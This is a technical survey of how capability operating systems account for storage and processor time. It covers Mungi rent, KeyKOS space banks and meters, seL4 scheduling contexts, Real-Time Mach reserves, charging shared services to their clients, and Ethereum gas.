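Each account receives a regular salary from a parent account. To stop users from saving enough to buy out everyone else, the system taxes the balance before it pays the salary. A balance of *β* salaries becomes *b*(1 − exp(−*β*/*b*)) salaries, where the administrator sets *b*, the most salaries an account can keep after tax. With *b* = 3, a user who comes back from leave with ten salaries saved has about 2.9 after tax.

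Mungi stops an overdrawn account from creating new objects but doesn't delete its existing ones. Heiser and his co-authors argue that only users can judge whether they still need their data. The Monash Password Capability System, one of Mungi's models, did remove objects that couldn't pay. In Mungi, the payer can delete any object charged to the account, even without a capability to the object. If someone destroys the account, the collector removes its objects on a later visit, much as if an operator had destroyed a space bank.

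Rent gives users a reason to clean up, and it affects those with the lowest balances first, but it doesn't set a firm limit on storage. The price stays fixed between collections, so a program could fill the disk before the next one. Mungi also allocates disk space only when a program first touches a page, and it doesn't check the account then. As the papers describe the scheme, a user with an overdrawn account could still fill a large object created earlier.

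The scheme's main advantage is speed, because programs don't wait for any accounting. *The Mungi Single-Address-Space Operating System* (Heiser, Elphinstone and colleagues, 1998) reports that on a 100-megahertz workstation, creating an object took 60 microseconds, with less than one microsecond spent updating the system's table of objects, and deleting an object took 150. The paper quotes 315 and 900 microseconds for the same operations in Opal, a similar system on a different machine of roughly comparable speed.

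These timings exclude the rent collector, so they don't show the total accounting overhead. In another version of the 1997 paper, Heiser, Lam and Russell say that nobody can assess the accounting prototype's performance until Mungi has real users. *A Resource Management Framework for Priority-Based Physical-Memory Allocation* (Cheung and Heiser, 2002) repeats that operations on objects carry no accounting overhead. The collector's work grows with the number of objects, since it has to visit each one.

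In Mungi, each capability contains a password. A new object at an old address gets new random passwords, so old capabilities don't match. But Mungi caches recent successful checks to save time, and a check cached for the old object could let someone into the new one. Cached checks therefore expire after a fixed period, and Mungi doesn't reuse a freed address for at least that long.

### Copies that reclamation can't reach

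Destroying a bank recovers the storage but not the information. If the print program copied half the document into its own pages before the operator destroyed the bank, it still has that half. It also keeps anything it received in messages, and nobody can recall text it has already sent to a printer.

Destroying a node removes the sixteen capabilities in it, but a program may have copied one of them into a node from another bank. That copy keeps working as long as the object it refers to exists.

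KeyKOS can also save a snapshot of the whole system to magnetic tape, and destroying a bank later doesn't erase its pages from the tape. On the disk, EROS can mark a page as zero without overwriting it, so the old bytes may remain there for a while. Programs can't read them, but someone who removed the disk might be able to.

To keep data from spreading, the owner has to act before a program receives it. In KeyKOS, a service called a factory can start the program inside a closed compartment. The objects inside hold no capabilities that would let them change anything outside, except ones that someone has audited. The owner can check this before handing over the data. Destroying the compartment's bank afterwards removes the program and its working copies of the data.

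## Granting processor time with KeyKOS meters

A space bank limits how much a program can store, but not how long it runs. A program with a single page can loop forever. Destroying its bank would stop it, but would also destroy its data. A grantor may only want to allow the program ten more seconds, or to bill a customer for the time a job takes. KeyKOS counts processor time with a separate object, the meter.

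### The parts of a meter

A meter is an ordinary node that the kernel interprets in a special way. Hardy describes it as having counters for the resources that processes use, a slot for a capability to the meter above, and a slot for a keeper. Because a node holds only capabilities, each counter has to be a number key, a capability that does nothing but give its holder a number.

A process runs only while its meter slot holds a capability to a valid meter. A meter is valid if the chain of meters above it reaches the prime meter, which the kernel provides and which is always valid. The time the process uses comes off its own meter and every meter above it. If any of them reaches zero, the process stops.

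The prime meter has an infinite supply of time, as Jonathan Shapiro explains in a reply to Shah (2026) in the cap-talk thread *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS*. The prime bank, by contrast, can allocate only as many pages as the disks hold. A processor supplies 86,400 seconds a day, and unused seconds can't be saved for later. A meter with an hour on it therefore permits an hour of use but doesn't reserve an hour.

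A program can't give processor time back after using it. A space bank's count falls when a program returns a page, so a careful program can work under the same limit for years. A meter's counter goes down whenever a process runs and goes up only when someone adds time. A program that runs indefinitely, such as a mail server, will eventually empty any meter that holds a finite amount of time, so someone has to decide whether to refill it.

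### Spending time and adding time

KeyKOS separates permission to use a meter from permission to change it. *Security in KeyKOS*, a 1986 conference paper by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes a meter key as authority to consume the resources that a meter defines, but not to change the contents of its slots. The service key is a capability to the underlying node, so its holder can read and replace everything in the meter. For example, the holder can add time, set the counter to zero, install a different keeper or move the meter under another meter.

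A program that holds only a meter key can still create new meters below that meter:

1. It buys a node from its space bank.
2. It puts its own meter key in the new node's slot for the meter above.
3. It writes an amount of time in the counter and puts a capability to a keeper in the keeper slot.
4. It asks the kernel, through its capability to the node, for a meter key to the new meter.
5. It installs that meter key in another process, or gives it to a program that wants to run processes of its own.

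The program that built the meter has the service key, because it bought the node. It can write any amount in the counter, even a million seconds when its own meter has ten. This is harmless because each second used is also deducted from the meter above, so everything under the new meter stops after ten seconds at most. The proof that cooperating programs can't exceed a space bank's limit also works for meters, counting seconds used instead of pages bought, as long as nobody refills the meter.

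Creating a meter doesn't take any time out of the one above it, so any time a job leaves unused stays in the manager's meter. To stop a job early, the manager uses the service key to set the counter to zero or to empty the slot for the meter above. Emptying that slot invalidates the meter and every meter below it, so a manager can stop a whole group of programs without knowing how many there are.

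### When a meter runs out

When a counter reaches zero, the running process stops but keeps its memory, its capabilities and its place in the program. Rajunas and colleagues emphasise that stopping destroys no information and that the process can continue once someone adds more time.

The kernel then calls a keeper. In the thread that Schnabel began, Bill Frantz said this was always the keeper of the meter that ran out, even if the process was using a different meter. A program can therefore stop while its own meter still has plenty of time, and whoever manages that meter may not be notified.

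The message to the keeper carries the service key to the empty meter and a resume key for the stopped process. The keeper can then do any of these:

- **Refill the meter.** It writes a new amount in the counter and uses the resume key, and the process carries on from where it stopped.
- **Wait.** KeyKOS has wait objects, which send a reply at a chosen time. A keeper can use one to refill a meter at the start of each hour.
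- **Refuse.** If it never uses the resume key, the process stays stopped, and someone can still inspect its data or restart it later.

A keeper that handles several meters shouldn't block while waiting on behalf of one, because calls about the others would queue. KeyKOS lets a program keep a resume key like any other capability, so the keeper can store the key in a node and accept the next call.

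The keeper also needs processor time, and its meter can't be below the one it looks after. In KeyKOS a called process runs on its own meter, so a keeper placed there would stop with everything else when the upper meter ran out, and nobody could refill it.

A keeper can act as a scheduler by refilling a meter in small amounts. If it allows a program 6 seconds in each minute and never refills before the next minute starts, the program gets at most a tenth of the processor in the long run. The program could still use 6 seconds at the end of one minute and another 6 at the start of the next, making other programs wait 12 seconds if the kernel let it run without a break.

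If a meter starts with *c* seconds and its keeper adds *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the processes under it can use up to *c* + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … seconds in all. A meter whose keeper always refills it has no limit of its own and only measures use. A grantor who wants a firm limit needs a keeper that will refuse, and must keep the service key away from anyone who might add time.

A careless keeper can't grant unlimited processor time, because it receives the service key only for the meter that ran out. It can write an enormous number there, but the processes under that meter will still stop when a meter higher up reaches zero. A process's effective limit is therefore the tightest among the meters above it whose keepers refuse to refill them.

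A crash can also restore time to a meter. Meters are nodes, so their counters are part of the snapshot that KeyKOS saved every five minutes in 1986. If the machine crashes four minutes after a snapshot, the restart restores the old counters along with the old data. Programs then repeat the lost work, but their meters record it only once. The meters therefore show less time than the processor spent, and a customer billed from them doesn't pay for the repeated work.

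### Three children under one meter

Suppose a manager has a meter with 100 seconds on it. She creates meters A, B and C below it with 60, 60 and 40 seconds, and gives each to a different program. KeyKOS allowed this even though the three add up to 160 seconds. Miller says this idea later inspired a "Fractal Reserve Bank" in Joule, a programming language that Agorics worked on in the 1990s.

| Event | Parent | A | B | C | Result |
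|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | all three can run |
| A's program runs for 50 seconds | 50 | 10 | 60 | 40 | all three can run |
| B's program runs for 50 seconds | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | all three stop |
| The parent's keeper adds 30 seconds | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 | all three can run |
| C's program runs for 30 seconds | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | all three stop |

The first time the parent runs out, every child still has time. C's program has not run yet and now cannot, though C still has all 40 of its seconds. Adding time to C would not help, because the parent is empty. Only someone who can change the parent can let C's program run.

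The keeper receives the resume key of the program that used the last of the time, so it learns which program that was, but not who used the most. B's program stopped the group, but A's program had used just as much. To be fair to C, the manager's keeper would have to read the children's counters, which requires their service keys.

Dividing the 100 seconds strictly would have kept some time for C's program, just as dividing a space bank strictly guarantees storage. But strict division is more wasteful for time than for storage, because idle processor time is lost for good while an unused page remains available.

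By the end of the table, the three programs have used 130 seconds under a meter that started with 100, because the keeper added 30. Someone who looked only at the starting amount would have expected them to stop sooner.

### Deducting time in advance

Updating every meter in the chain each time a process runs would be slow. KeyKOS switches between processes very often, because programs consist of many small objects that call one another. Rajunas and colleagues give a figure of about 200 machine instructions per call. Each call can switch the processor to a different meter, and updating five counters on every switch would add considerably to that figure.

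According to Frantz, the kernel avoided this by deducting some time from a meter and all the meters above it in one step and keeping that time in a cache attached to the lowest meter. A process then ran on the cached time without changing any counters.

The IBM 370 had a hardware timer that counted down while a program ran and interrupted the processor at zero. The kernel loaded this timer, along with the process's registers, whenever it started a process. It never loaded more time than the meter's cache contained, so a process could only use time that the kernel had already deducted from every meter in the chain. When the timer ran out, any other program waiting for the processor could run.

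Suppose the kernel takes 2 seconds at a time and runs processes in slices of a tenth of a second. It deducts 2 seconds from A and from the parent, which leaves 58 and 98. A's program can now run for twenty slices before the kernel updates either counter again. Without the cache, they would require forty updates instead of two. In a chain of five finite meters, caching would reduce the number of updates from a hundred to five.

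Caching could make a meter appear empty before all its time was spent. A's program might go to sleep with 1.5 of the parent's seconds in its cache while the parent had nothing left and B's program was ready to run. The kernel therefore scavenged the caches below a higher meter when that meter got low, which made their unused time available to other programs.

A counter may show less time than its programs have left, but never more, so a program can't overrun its limit before the kernel updates the counter.

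The measurement wasn't perfectly repeatable. Frantz says the timer's precision was close to the machine's cycle time, but the charge included some of the time the processor took to handle an interrupt or start a process. The same program's running time could also vary with the contents of the processor's cache. This hardly matters for billing, but two runs of the same job might not stop at the same instruction.

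### How much meters were used

Hardy's description allows a meter to have several counters. But Rajunas and colleagues wrote in 1986 that processor time was "currently the only metered resource", and the planned charges for memory and disk traffic were never added.

Since each KeyKOS application had a machine to itself, nobody needed meters to divide the processor or work out who had used it. Frantz adds in a later message that the developers built meters to charge for processor time. They also expected meters to be good for scheduling, but never implemented that use.

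KeyKOS therefore offers good evidence that a kernel can count time against a chain of limits with acceptable overhead. It doesn't show how meters behave when many programs compete for the same processor, or whether people can write keepers that divide time sensibly. According to Bomberger and colleagues, one of the original requirements was to run several copies of several operating systems on a single machine. That would have been a real test of meters if each copy had run under its own meter and a keeper had divided time among them.

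### Shapiro's criticisms

In Schnabel's thread in 2020, Shapiro gave his reasons for abandoning meters. He gave them again in May 2026, when Shah asked whether EROS and CapROS had kept the KeyKOS approach to scheduling, and said he had needed to refresh his memory of how meters worked. Most of his objections are about sharing the processor from moment to moment, the use of meters that KeyKOS never implemented.

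**Dividing time among children.** When several meters under one parent have time, something has to decide which of their programs runs next. Shapiro says the amounts on the children were supposed to imply their shares of the parent's time. With the example's amounts of 60, 60 and 40, A's and B's programs would each get three seconds for every two that C's got.

But the amounts change as programs run. After the first refill, A, B and C have 10, 10 and 40 seconds left. If the shares followed these numbers, C's program would get four times as much as either of the others, although nobody had decided that it should. If the shares followed the original amounts, the kernel would need to store them separately and decide what a refill does to them. Shapiro says that researchers in the 1990s had little success finding a fair way to implement the idea. He had earlier said that implementations of systems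 that allocate processor time through markets all had significant problems with starvation, where a program waits indefinitely for its turn.

KeyKOS ran on one processor at a time, even on machines that had more. With four processors, programs could empty the 100-second meter in 25 seconds, and all four processors might need to update the same counters at once. Scavenging would also become harder, because a cache could belong to a program running on another processor.

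Shapiro considers giving each processor its own prime meter but objects that this doesn't help to decide where a process should run. A process runs faster on the processor it used last, whose cache still holds some of its data, so moving it to an idle processor slows it down. Shah had asked whether a process that is ready to run should displace the one now on its old processor or move to another, and a meter doesn't hold the information needed to decide. Modern chips complicate this further by combining fast and slow processors, so a second on one gets more work done than a second on another.

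A meter limits how much processor time a program can use but doesn't guarantee when the program gets it. KeyKOS treated one moment as being as good as another, and Shapiro thinks it got away with this because most processes spend most of their time waiting. A program that controls a car's brakes needs a few milliseconds of processor time at regular intervals, and it needs them on time, so an hour at some point in the day wouldn't meet its needs.

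Others who have worked on the problem agree. Gernot Heiser, whose group develops seL4, wrote in Schnabel's thread that meters capture access to the processor but aren't really suitable for real-time systems, which have to meet deadlines. He has an interest in the matter, since seL4 has a rival design. *FlaRe*, a paper on another capability system for processor time, argues more generally that capabilities suit memory because one page is as good as another, and allocating memory to one program needn't affect the rest. Whether a program meets its deadlines, though, depends on everything else that is running, so it is hard to grant timeliness to one program separately.

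A single-level store makes guarantees harder still, because the kernel can move any page to disk when memory is short. A program that has the processor but not its data must wait for the disk. Shapiro points out that the program may lose its pages again before its next turn and never make progress. Meters are nodes, so the kernel can move them to disk too, which can leave the programs that depend on them without a turn.

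In 2026 Shapiro said that the meter hierarchy had no bound, which gave clever abusers ways to interfere with scheduling. In 2020 he had said more precisely that the height of the tree was limited but its width was not. Schnabel also recalled reading that there was a maximum depth, perhaps sixteen levels. Shapiro's 2020 account is probably the one to rely on, because it explains what goes wrong.

When the kernel collects cached time near the top of the tree, it may have to visit every meter below. A program that creates thousands of meters can make this take a long time, and other programs have to wait. Each meter uses a node from the program's space bank, so a strict limit on nodes would restrict this abuse. The limit might have to be very low, however, because a few thousand nodes take up only a modest amount of storage but can hold enough meters to make the search slow. Shapiro's group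 wanted to prove that every kernel operation finishes within a fixed time, and he concluded that such a kernel could not include meters.

Some of these criticisms matter less when meters are used to limit or bill a program's total use. Which program runs first, and whether it starts on time, then matters little. A budget of processor-seconds still makes sense on several processors, although the kernel has to do more work to enforce it. The size of the tree still matters, because one customer's meters can slow down everyone else. Shapiro said he couldn't identify any use for which meters are better than newer approaches, but he expected Frantz and Charles Landau to disagree and to have good arguments.

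### What EROS did instead

Shapiro says it was obvious when he started on EROS in the 1990s that something had to replace meters, and that Hardy reluctantly agreed. In 2026 he summed up the outcome as "we never got to it in EROS". According to his 2020 message, EROS used simple priorities to get going, and his group moved on to Coyotos before starting on the permanent replacement.

*EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999), the main paper on that system, doesn't contradict this. It compared basic operations, such as sending a message between processes, with similar operations in Linux and found that they generally took a comparable amount of time. Those measurements cover single operations run on their own. They don't test how the system divides the processor when several programs need it at once, which a replacement for meters would have had to do.

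A priority ranks programs but doesn't set an amount of time, so it can't run out, and a high-priority program can keep lower ones waiting for as long as it has work to do. An EROS program needed a grant to use storage, but priorities alone gave its grantor no way to limit its total processor time.

A program that takes over the processor is a particular danger in a system that saves running processes, because restarting the machine brings the program back. Shapiro mentions the problem when he argues that the tool for stopping runaway programs must have a higher priority than anything else. A meter would stop such a program without anyone intervening, provided that its keeper didn't refill it.

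For the permanent design, Shapiro settled on two levels of scheduling. A central scheduler would run the upper level from a fixed table, and the lower level would use ordinary priorities. He wrote in 2026 that nobody had implemented the design, though the Coyotos code might contain an incomplete sketch, so he had no timings to report. He also doubts that any one method can suit every application. A car's scheduler wastes a fair amount of processor time to guarantee that each task can run when it needs to, which would be a poor choice for a machine shared by paying customers.

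The CapROS project describes CapROS as a real-time system that combines old ideas about capabilities with newer ones about resource management. Nobody in Shah's thread explained how it schedules programs. Miller suggested learning from seL4, and Shapiro agreed. In seL4, scheduling contexts give a thread a budget of processor time in each period.

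## Guaranteeing a share of time and charging services to their clients

A KeyKOS meter doesn't guarantee when a program runs, which is a problem for both video players and programs that control a car's brakes. Suppose a video player shows ten frames a second and needs 30 ms of processor time for each. If another program occupies the processor for two seconds, the player misses 20 frames, no matter how much time is left on its meter.

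### Processor reserves

*Processor Capacity Reserves* (Mercer, Savage and Tokuda, 1994) reported tests of threads competing for processor time on a 33-megahertz PC running Real-Time Mach, a research kernel. One thread (a sequence of instructions that the kernel schedules separately) needed 16 ms of processor time in every 40 ms, and five others competed with it. Under ordinary time-sharing, the thread got almost no processor time for about 0.7 seconds and then caught up in a burst, a pattern that would be useless to a video player.

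A processor reserve is a kernel object that sets aside a computation time *C* in every period *T*, which gives a program a share *C*/*T* of the processor. With a reserve, one thread got a steady 40 percent even with five others running.

Describing what a program needs takes a period as well as a share. Thirty percent of a processor could mean 30 ms in every 100 ms or 300 ms in every second. The video player needs 30 ms in every 100 ms, because with the longer period its 300 ms might come all at once at the end of each second. A compilation that needs 60 seconds of processor time takes 200 seconds at a 30 percent share with either period, and the longer one wastes less time on switching between programs.

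Before the kernel grants a reserve, it checks that it can honour the new reserve along with those already granted. Reserves that total 100 percent of the processor may still be impossible to honour. Suppose one program needs 5 ms in every 10 ms and another needs 7 ms in every 14 ms, and the kernel always runs the one with the shorter period first. The first program runs from 0 to 5 ms and the second from 5 to 10 ms. The first then starts its next period and runs until 15 ms, so the second has had only 5 of its 7 ms when its period ends at 14 ms.

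If the kernel gives higher priority to programs with shorter periods, *n* independent programs always get their time when

*C*₁/*T*₁ + … + *C*ₙ/*T*ₙ ≤ *n*(2^(1/*n*) − 1)

The bound is 83 percent for two programs and 78 percent for three, and it approaches 69 percent as the number grows. It is cautious, since Mercer and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average limit was 88 percent. Programs can use the whole processor if each period is a multiple of every shorter one, or if the kernel always runs the program with the nearest deadline. Under the nearest-deadline rule, the second program in the example above would have continued until 12 ms and finished on time. These limits ignore the time spent switching between programs, and Mercer and colleagues suggest leaving perhaps 5 to 10 percent unreserved to allow for inaccurate measurement and for programs that wait for one another.

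A program can't save reserved time for later. Mercer (1997), in *Operating System Resource Reservation for Real-Time and Multimedia Applications*, explains that a program waiting for a message when its reserved time comes loses whatever it hasn't used by the end of the period. The kernel can run other programs in the gap, so the processor needn't be idle. If a program could carry its time over, it could use several periods' worth in one burst, and the kernel could no longer guarantee the others their shares.

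A reserve guarantees a program a minimum share of the processor but doesn't limit the program to that share. A thread that has used up its reserve competes with the ordinary time-sharing programs for whatever time is left. In an earlier paper of the same name, published in 1993, Mercer and colleagues ran a thread with a 20 percent reserve beside just one other reserved thread, and at one point the first was using about 70 percent of the processor. A grantor who wants to limit or bill a program's total use would need another mechanism.

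EROS may have had reserves too. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018) write in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* that EROS combined reserves with capabilities, and cite the main EROS paper. Shapiro recalls only simple priorities and a replacement for meters that his group never got to. Both accounts could be right, since the reserves that Lyons and colleagues describe were optional, and programs without one still needed another way to share the processor.

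### Scheduling contexts in seL4

In the seL4 kernel, a scheduling context is an object that programs reach through capabilities, like a page or a thread. It gives access to one processor core and has a budget *C* and a period *T*, with *C* no larger than *T*. A thread can't run without a scheduling context. When the thread has used up the budget, it stops until the kernel restores some of it, even if the processor is idle.

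A scheduling context therefore only limits a thread's time, and any guarantee comes from the threads' priorities. The kernel runs the highest-priority thread that is ready and has budget left, so a thread can count on its share only if all the threads of equal or higher priority together leave it enough time. The kernel doesn't check this, so whoever assigns the budgets has to do the calculation that Real-Time Mach did when it granted a reserve.

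Lyons and colleagues left the check out of the kernel so that a system's designer can overcommit the processor. A program that must never be late needs a budget for its worst-case running time, which may be orders of magnitude longer than its usual one. If the kernel enforced strict division, the processor would be idle most of the time. With fixed priorities, a designer can keep the important threads within the bound and overcommit the rest. If all the threads need their time at once, the lowest-priority ones don't get theirs.

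A thread with *C* equal to *T* has no limit and can use all the time that higher-priority threads leave unused. This suits background work if its priority is low.

The kernel also prevents a thread from using two budgets back to back. The KeyKOS keeper that refilled a meter with 6 seconds at the start of each minute allowed a program to run for 12 seconds across the boundary between minutes. seL4 returns time to a thread one period after the thread used it, so the thread can't use more than *C* in any stretch of length *T*. If a thread with that same allowance runs from the 54th to the 60th second of one minute, it has to wait until the 54th second of the next.

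The kernel keeps a list of amounts of time and when each becomes available. Each entry takes 16 bytes, and the smallest scheduling context, at 256 bytes, has room for eight entries on a 64-bit processor. If other threads often interrupt a thread, its list can fill up, and the kernel then discards some of the thread's unused budget. The designer can make the context larger or accept the loss.

### A driver and a control loop

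In the thread that Shah began, Gernot Heiser gave an example of a system with two tasks. A network driver must respond within a few microseconds or lose packets. A control loop, which matters more, must finish some work every 10 ms.

| Thread | Priority | Budget *C* | Period *T* | Share *C*/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network driver | 100 | 3 µs | 10 µs | 30% |
| Control loop | 50 | 5 ms | 10 ms | 50% |

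The driver has the higher priority because it must respond sooner, even though losing a packet is less serious than losing control of the machine. With priorities alone, a bug that put the driver in an endless loop would stop the control loop permanently. If the control loop had the higher priority, it could run for 5 ms without a break, and the driver would miss 500 periods.

With the budgets, the driver can take 3 µs out of every 10, which leaves 7 µs for the control loop. The control loop needs 5,000 µs, so it finishes in the driver's 715th period, about 7.15 ms after it started. It meets its 10 ms deadline whether the driver is working properly or looping.

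The two shares add up to 80 percent, just within the 83 percent bound for two programs. The exact limit here is 100 percent, because the longer period, 10 ms, is a multiple of the shorter one, 10 µs. The control loop could therefore have had up to 7 ms in each of its periods.

Heiser's figures leave out switching time, which matters a lot when the period is 10 µs. Lyons and colleagues measured about 1,800 cycles from an interrupt to the thread that handles it on a one-gigahertz ARM board. That is 1.8 µs, more than half the driver's budget. The same step took about 0.4 µs on a 3.1-gigahertz Intel processor. Heiser's example shows how budgets work, but it would need longer periods on a slow processor.

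### Who sets the budgets

Anyone who holds untyped memory can create a scheduling context, but it starts with a budget of zero. Each core has a scheduling-control capability, and only its holder can set a context's budget and period.

The holder of a scheduling context can't divide it the way a space bank can be divided into sub-banks. A manager with half a core who wants to give each of four teams an eighth of the core has to ask the holder of the scheduling-control capability to set up four new contexts. Heiser wrote in May 2026 that he had considered a way to split a budget but hadn't seen a convincing use for it that other methods wouldn't serve. He remained open to the idea while his group worked out a formal model of the scheduler.

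One reason for his hesitation is that pieces of time are worth less than the whole, because each switch between threads uses some of it. Lyons and colleagues compare time to land, an analogy they credit to Mark Miller. If a plot is too small for a house, a second plot of the same size somewhere else doesn't help. Two separate pages of memory, by contrast, can be mapped side by side in a program's address space.

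Composite, another research kernel, lets a holder delegate time, with a fixed limit on delegations. Lyons and colleagues point out that Composite can't withdraw such a grant until it has no time left, whereas a holder in seL4 can revoke a capability to a scheduling context at any time.

As a partial substitute, the manager can run a scheduler thread on her own scheduling context. The scheduler chooses a team's thread and lends it the rest of the context's current budget. The teams then take turns under her limit, and the scheduler decides how much time each one gets. But the teams depend on the scheduler, and each turn requires a switch.

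seL4 has a second, older scheduler above this one, which divides time between groups of programs according to a fixed table. The arrangement resembles the two levels that Shapiro planned for Coyotos. Heiser calls the upper level the worst design decision in seL4, because his group chose it to make a proof of confidentiality easier, and says they don't use it in any of their own designs.

### What the 2018 experiments measured

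Lyons and colleagues added scheduling contexts to seL4 and compared the result with the unmodified kernel on the ARM board and the Intel machine. These are the costs of basic operations, in processor cycles:

| Operation | ARM, before | ARM, after | Intel, before | Intel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a service | 288 | 350 | 448 | 455 |
| Reply and wait for the next call | 313 | 339 | 431 | 450 |
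| Respond to an interrupt | 1,604 | 1,813 | 1,144 | 1,245 |
| Switch to a higher-priority thread | 1,910 | 2,778 | 1,512 | 2,100 |

A call and its reply together take 15 percent longer on ARM and 3 percent longer on Intel. The paper's text describes the increase as a few percent on both, which understates the ARM result. Switching threads takes about 40 percent longer because the kernel has to read and reset a timer. The kernel avoids most of these switches when one program calls another, so this increase should matter less in practice than in the table.

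A test with a whole application supports this. Redis, an in-memory data store, handled 138,700 operations a second on the old kernel and 138,500 on the new one when both handled interrupts the same way. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

The team then tested whether a budget protects one program from another. They ran Linux in a virtual machine at high priority, with a program inside it that used all the processor time it could get. A small server that echoed network packets ran at low priority on the same core. Linux had a period of 10 ms, and the team raised its budget from 1 ms to 10 ms in steps, with ten runs at each step.

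The longest delay to a packet matched Linux's budget at every step up to 9 ms. At 10 ms, where Linux had no effective limit, the delays rose to about 30 ms. The budget therefore limits how late the low-priority server can be, but the server can still be late by as much as Linux's whole budget. A designer who wants shorter delays has to give the noisy program a smaller budget and a shorter period, which causes more context switches.

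In a similar test, Redis ran at a lower priority than a thread that only used processor time. Redis's throughput rose in proportion to the time that the thread's budget left over.

Another experiment deliberately overloaded the processor with three programs, which recognised images, converted pictures and played music, in descending order of importance. Image recognition had the longest period and therefore started with the lowest priority. As the first two programs needed more time, a manager program raised the priority of the important ones. In the last stage, image recognition completed all 111 of its jobs on time, picture conversion missed 89 of its 155 deadlines, and the music player missed every one. The manager program, rather than the kernel, decides which programs miss their deadlines in an overload.

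The tests were short and used one or two machines. The new code added about 2,000 lines to the kernel, or 14 percent, and the team was still working on its formal verification in 2018. Heiser said in 2026 that some details were under review and that he wouldn't guarantee that the current implementation always does the right thing. He also said his group hadn't yet written a paper about experience with it.

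### Who pays for a shared service

Budgets raise a further problem when one program asks another to do work for it, because the resources used should be charged to the program that asked. The same applies when an AI agent passes work to another agent.

Charging the wrong program also breaks the guarantee. In another of their tests, Mercer and colleagues gave a thread a 40 percent reserve and had it call a server to do nearly all its work. The server had no reserve of its own and couldn't use the client's, so it competed with five other threads under time-sharing. The client and server together sometimes used more than 40 percent and sometimes made no progress.

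The four arrangements below differ in which party they charge, who can use up whose allowance, and what happens when an allowance runs out in the middle of a request.

### A service that runs on its own meter

A called process in KeyKOS runs on its own meter, so the caller is charged for the instructions that send the request but not for those that answer it. A client with one second left on its meter can request a compilation that uses a minute of processor time, charged to the compiler's owner.

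Clients can therefore use up the service's meter. When the meter reaches zero, the service stops in the middle of a request, and the client who made that request has to wait. Other callers must wait too, because a KeyKOS process accepts a new call only after finishing the last one. A client who has used very little of the service's time can therefore be blocked by one who has used a lot.

The meter's keeper can refill it, and the request then continues without losing work. But the keeper acts for the service's owner, so the owner either keeps paying or lets every client wait. To recover the cost, the owner must separately record who asked for what and collect the money some other way.

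The service can't use up the client's processor time, although it can hold up the client by never answering.

KeyKOS programmers could avoid some of this in a service like Hardy's compiler, which starts a new process for each compilation. The compiler could give that process a meter that the client sent with the request, so that if the meter ran out, only that client's compilation would stop. This requires a separate process for each request, and it doesn't work for a service that has to keep shared data in one place.

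### Time that the client lends for the call

Real-Time Mach solved the problem in the server experiment by passing the client's reserve along with the call, so that the server charged its work to that reserve. When the test was repeated, the client used 2 to 3 percent of the processor and the server about 36 percent, and together they kept a steady rate.

seL4 does much the same with scheduling contexts. A server that has none of its own, called a passive server, can't run until a client calls it. The client lends its scheduling context with the call and stops. The server runs on the client's budget, and the context goes back to the client with the reply. If the server calls another passive server, it lends the context on, and the kernel keeps a record of the chain so that the context returns to its owner.

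This works on one core. If a passive server last ran on a different core, the kernel moves it to the client's core. In the 2018 tests, adding cores did not increase the throughput of a single passive server that encrypted data, because it could serve only one client at a time. With one server thread on each core, throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of cores.

A client can't use up the server's time, because the server has none, but a faulty server can use up the client's whole budget for that period and make it miss a deadline. A client can only lend its whole scheduling context, so to risk only part of its time it would need to make the call from a second thread with a smaller budget.

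A client can also delay a server's other clients. Suppose a client gets 1 ms of processor time every second and calls the server when that budget has almost run out. The server stops partway through the request and may have to wait most of a second for the client's budget to return. The other clients have to wait too, including one that controls a motor.

Some kernels deal with this by having the waiting clients pay to finish the stuck request. Lyons and colleagues object that this charges them for someone else's mistake, and that every client then has to set aside enough time for the longest request that any other might make. seL4 instead can call a timeout handler, an ordinary program that resembles the keeper of a KeyKOS meter. The handler can do one of several things:

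- **Give the server a one-off emergency budget**, so that it can finish the request.
- **Increase the client's budget**, if the handler has the scheduling-control capability.
- **Undo the unfinished work**, and reply to the client on the server's behalf.
- **Destroy the client**, and restart the server.

With the third choice, a client never waits longer than the largest budget of any other client plus the cleanup time.

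The 2018 team timed these choices with the encryption server and two clients whose budgets were too small for their requests. With nothing useful in the processor's cache, the slowest choice took at most 5 µs on Intel and 25 µs on ARM. When the handler undid unfinished work and processor time was scarce, each client's throughput was close to proportional to its own budget, so neither client slowed the other down.

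Encryption is an easy case because the server alternates between two buffers, one of which always holds finished work. The server can go back to that buffer at once and tell the client how much it has encrypted. The timings don't include undoing more complicated work. A server that had already sent a message or moved a file might not be able to go back at all, in which case its handler would have to supply the time for it to finish.

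### Storage from the client's bank

A service also needs storage to do its work, and lending it a scheduling context doesn't provide any. In KeyKOS, a client can supply the storage by sending the service a capability for a space bank.

Factories make it practical to charge services to their clients. A factory holds a program and sets up a new process to run it for each request. Hardy explains in his patent on the idea that the requestor can use the program without being able to inspect it. A domain creator builds each process from the bank it receives, so if the requestor supplies that bank, the program's owner provides no storage for these processes, however many clients there are.

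When each client supplies the space bank for its own copy of a program, clients can't exhaust the owner's storage or one another's. But a program can use up the bank it receives, so a careful client creates a sub-bank with a limit and sends that. If the program requests a page beyond the limit, the bank refuses the request. A well-written program can then report the failure or save its finished work. A program that can't continue without the page stops, and the client can raise the limit and resume it. Other clients' copies of the program are unaffected.

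A loan of storage, unlike a loan of time, doesn't end when the service replies. If the service keeps a result in pages from the client's bank, those pages count against the client until someone sells them back. The client needs to keep a record of which sub-bank it gave to which service, or pages that nobody uses will keep counting against it.

The program's owner also risks exposing the program's data to the client. Paying for a page doesn't let the client read it, because a real bank only buys, sells, counts and reclaims pages. However, a bank is an ordinary process, and a client could supply a capability to an imitation instead. The imitation could buy pages from a real bank, pass them on, and keep copies of their capabilities, which would let it read whatever the program stored in them. The factory or the program has to check that a bank is genuine before putting secrets in its pages.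 It could ask a bank it already trusts, because all real banks belong to one tree.

### Gas that the caller forwards

Ethereum is a public network of computers that keep a shared record of accounts and run programs called contracts. Every computer that checks the record has to rerun the contracts, so a contract that never stopped would block them all. Each instruction therefore uses a fixed number of units called gas. A user who sends a transaction sets a limit on the gas it may use and pays for each unit it uses.

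When one contract calls another, it states how much gas to forward. The called contract can't use more than that, and any unused gas goes back to the caller. Since October 2016, a contract has been able to forward at most 63/64 of the gas it has left. If it asks to forward more, the call goes ahead with the maximum.

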